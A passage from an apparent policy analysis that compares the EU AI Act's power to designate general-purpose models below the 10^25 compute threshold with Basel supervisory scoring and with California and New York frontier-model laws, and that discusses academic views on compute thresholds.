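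A small developer is unlikely to be that far ahead in its methods, though distillation might close part of the gap. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10²⁵ while leading developers keep increasing their compute, the more common mistake will be to include models that are no longer among the most advanced. Their providers would have good reason to ask for exemptions, as providers above the DMA thresholds have often done.

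### The Basel and AI Act powers compared

| | Basel scoring of G-SIBs | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Exceptional cases, which should be rare | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models; only exemptions are "exceptional" |
| Decision-maker | The FSB and national authorities, after a recommendation from the Basel Committee | The Commission alone |
| Who can start the process | Home and host supervisors | The Commission, or the panel by a majority vote |
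| Evidence | Documented and verifiable information, including ten ancillary indicators without weights | Seven criteria without weights, one of which includes a presumption |
| Burden of proof | Heavier for a home supervisor that wants a lower requirement and for others that want a higher one | On the Commission below the threshold, on the provider above it |
| Direction | Up or down | Designation adds a model; an exemption or reassessment can take one out |
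| Deadline | The yearly list | None for designation; two weeks for processing an alert |
| Publicity | Scores can be recalculated from published data; no duty to publish reasons | A public list of models; no duty in Article 52 to publish reasons |

On paper, the Commission's power is easier to use than supervisory judgment in the Basel scoring, because the Commission doesn't need a foreign regulator's consent and the law doesn't require it to keep designations rare.

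The yearly list, by contrast, gives Basel supervisors a regular occasion to ask whether a score is misleading. The AI Act does not require the Commission to review models below 10²⁵ operations at any particular time, so a model can go undesignated without anyone having considered it.

The Commission also has less data. A provider at 9 × 10²⁴ operations has no duty to report how close it is to the threshold. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, but the Act exempts open-source models unless they are in the systemic-risk class. DeepSeek published its figures voluntarily. If another open-source developer did not, the Commission might have to estimate them.

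### California and New York

Two American states have adopted similar thresholds without a comparable power to designate models below them. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review these definitions every year and recommend changes, which would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

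The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 included in its definition a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's. Neither state's law appears to let an official designate an individual model that falls below the threshold.

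### Whether to expect designations

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. If that is right, the threshold will keep missing models that matter, and the Commission will need its power to designate them.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. A regulator using compute this way sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly every worrying model, then exempts the harmless ones. On their view, a regulator with a well-chosen threshold would exempt more models than it added.

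For capability, Heim and Koessler's view seems the better guide to the next year or two. The leading developers' models were very probably trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, and R1 shows how quickly a surprising model below that threshold can fall behind. Designating R1 would have mattered only if the Commission had acted within months, and it has never had to show that it can act that quickly on an AI model.

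A popular model doesn't lose its reach when leading developers train a bigger one. A cheap model that thousands of European firms build into their products could stay important for years, which would give the Commission time to gather evidence. But the Commission would have to show that popularity alone can create systemic risk, and it might prefer to wait until a model has already caused serious trouble.
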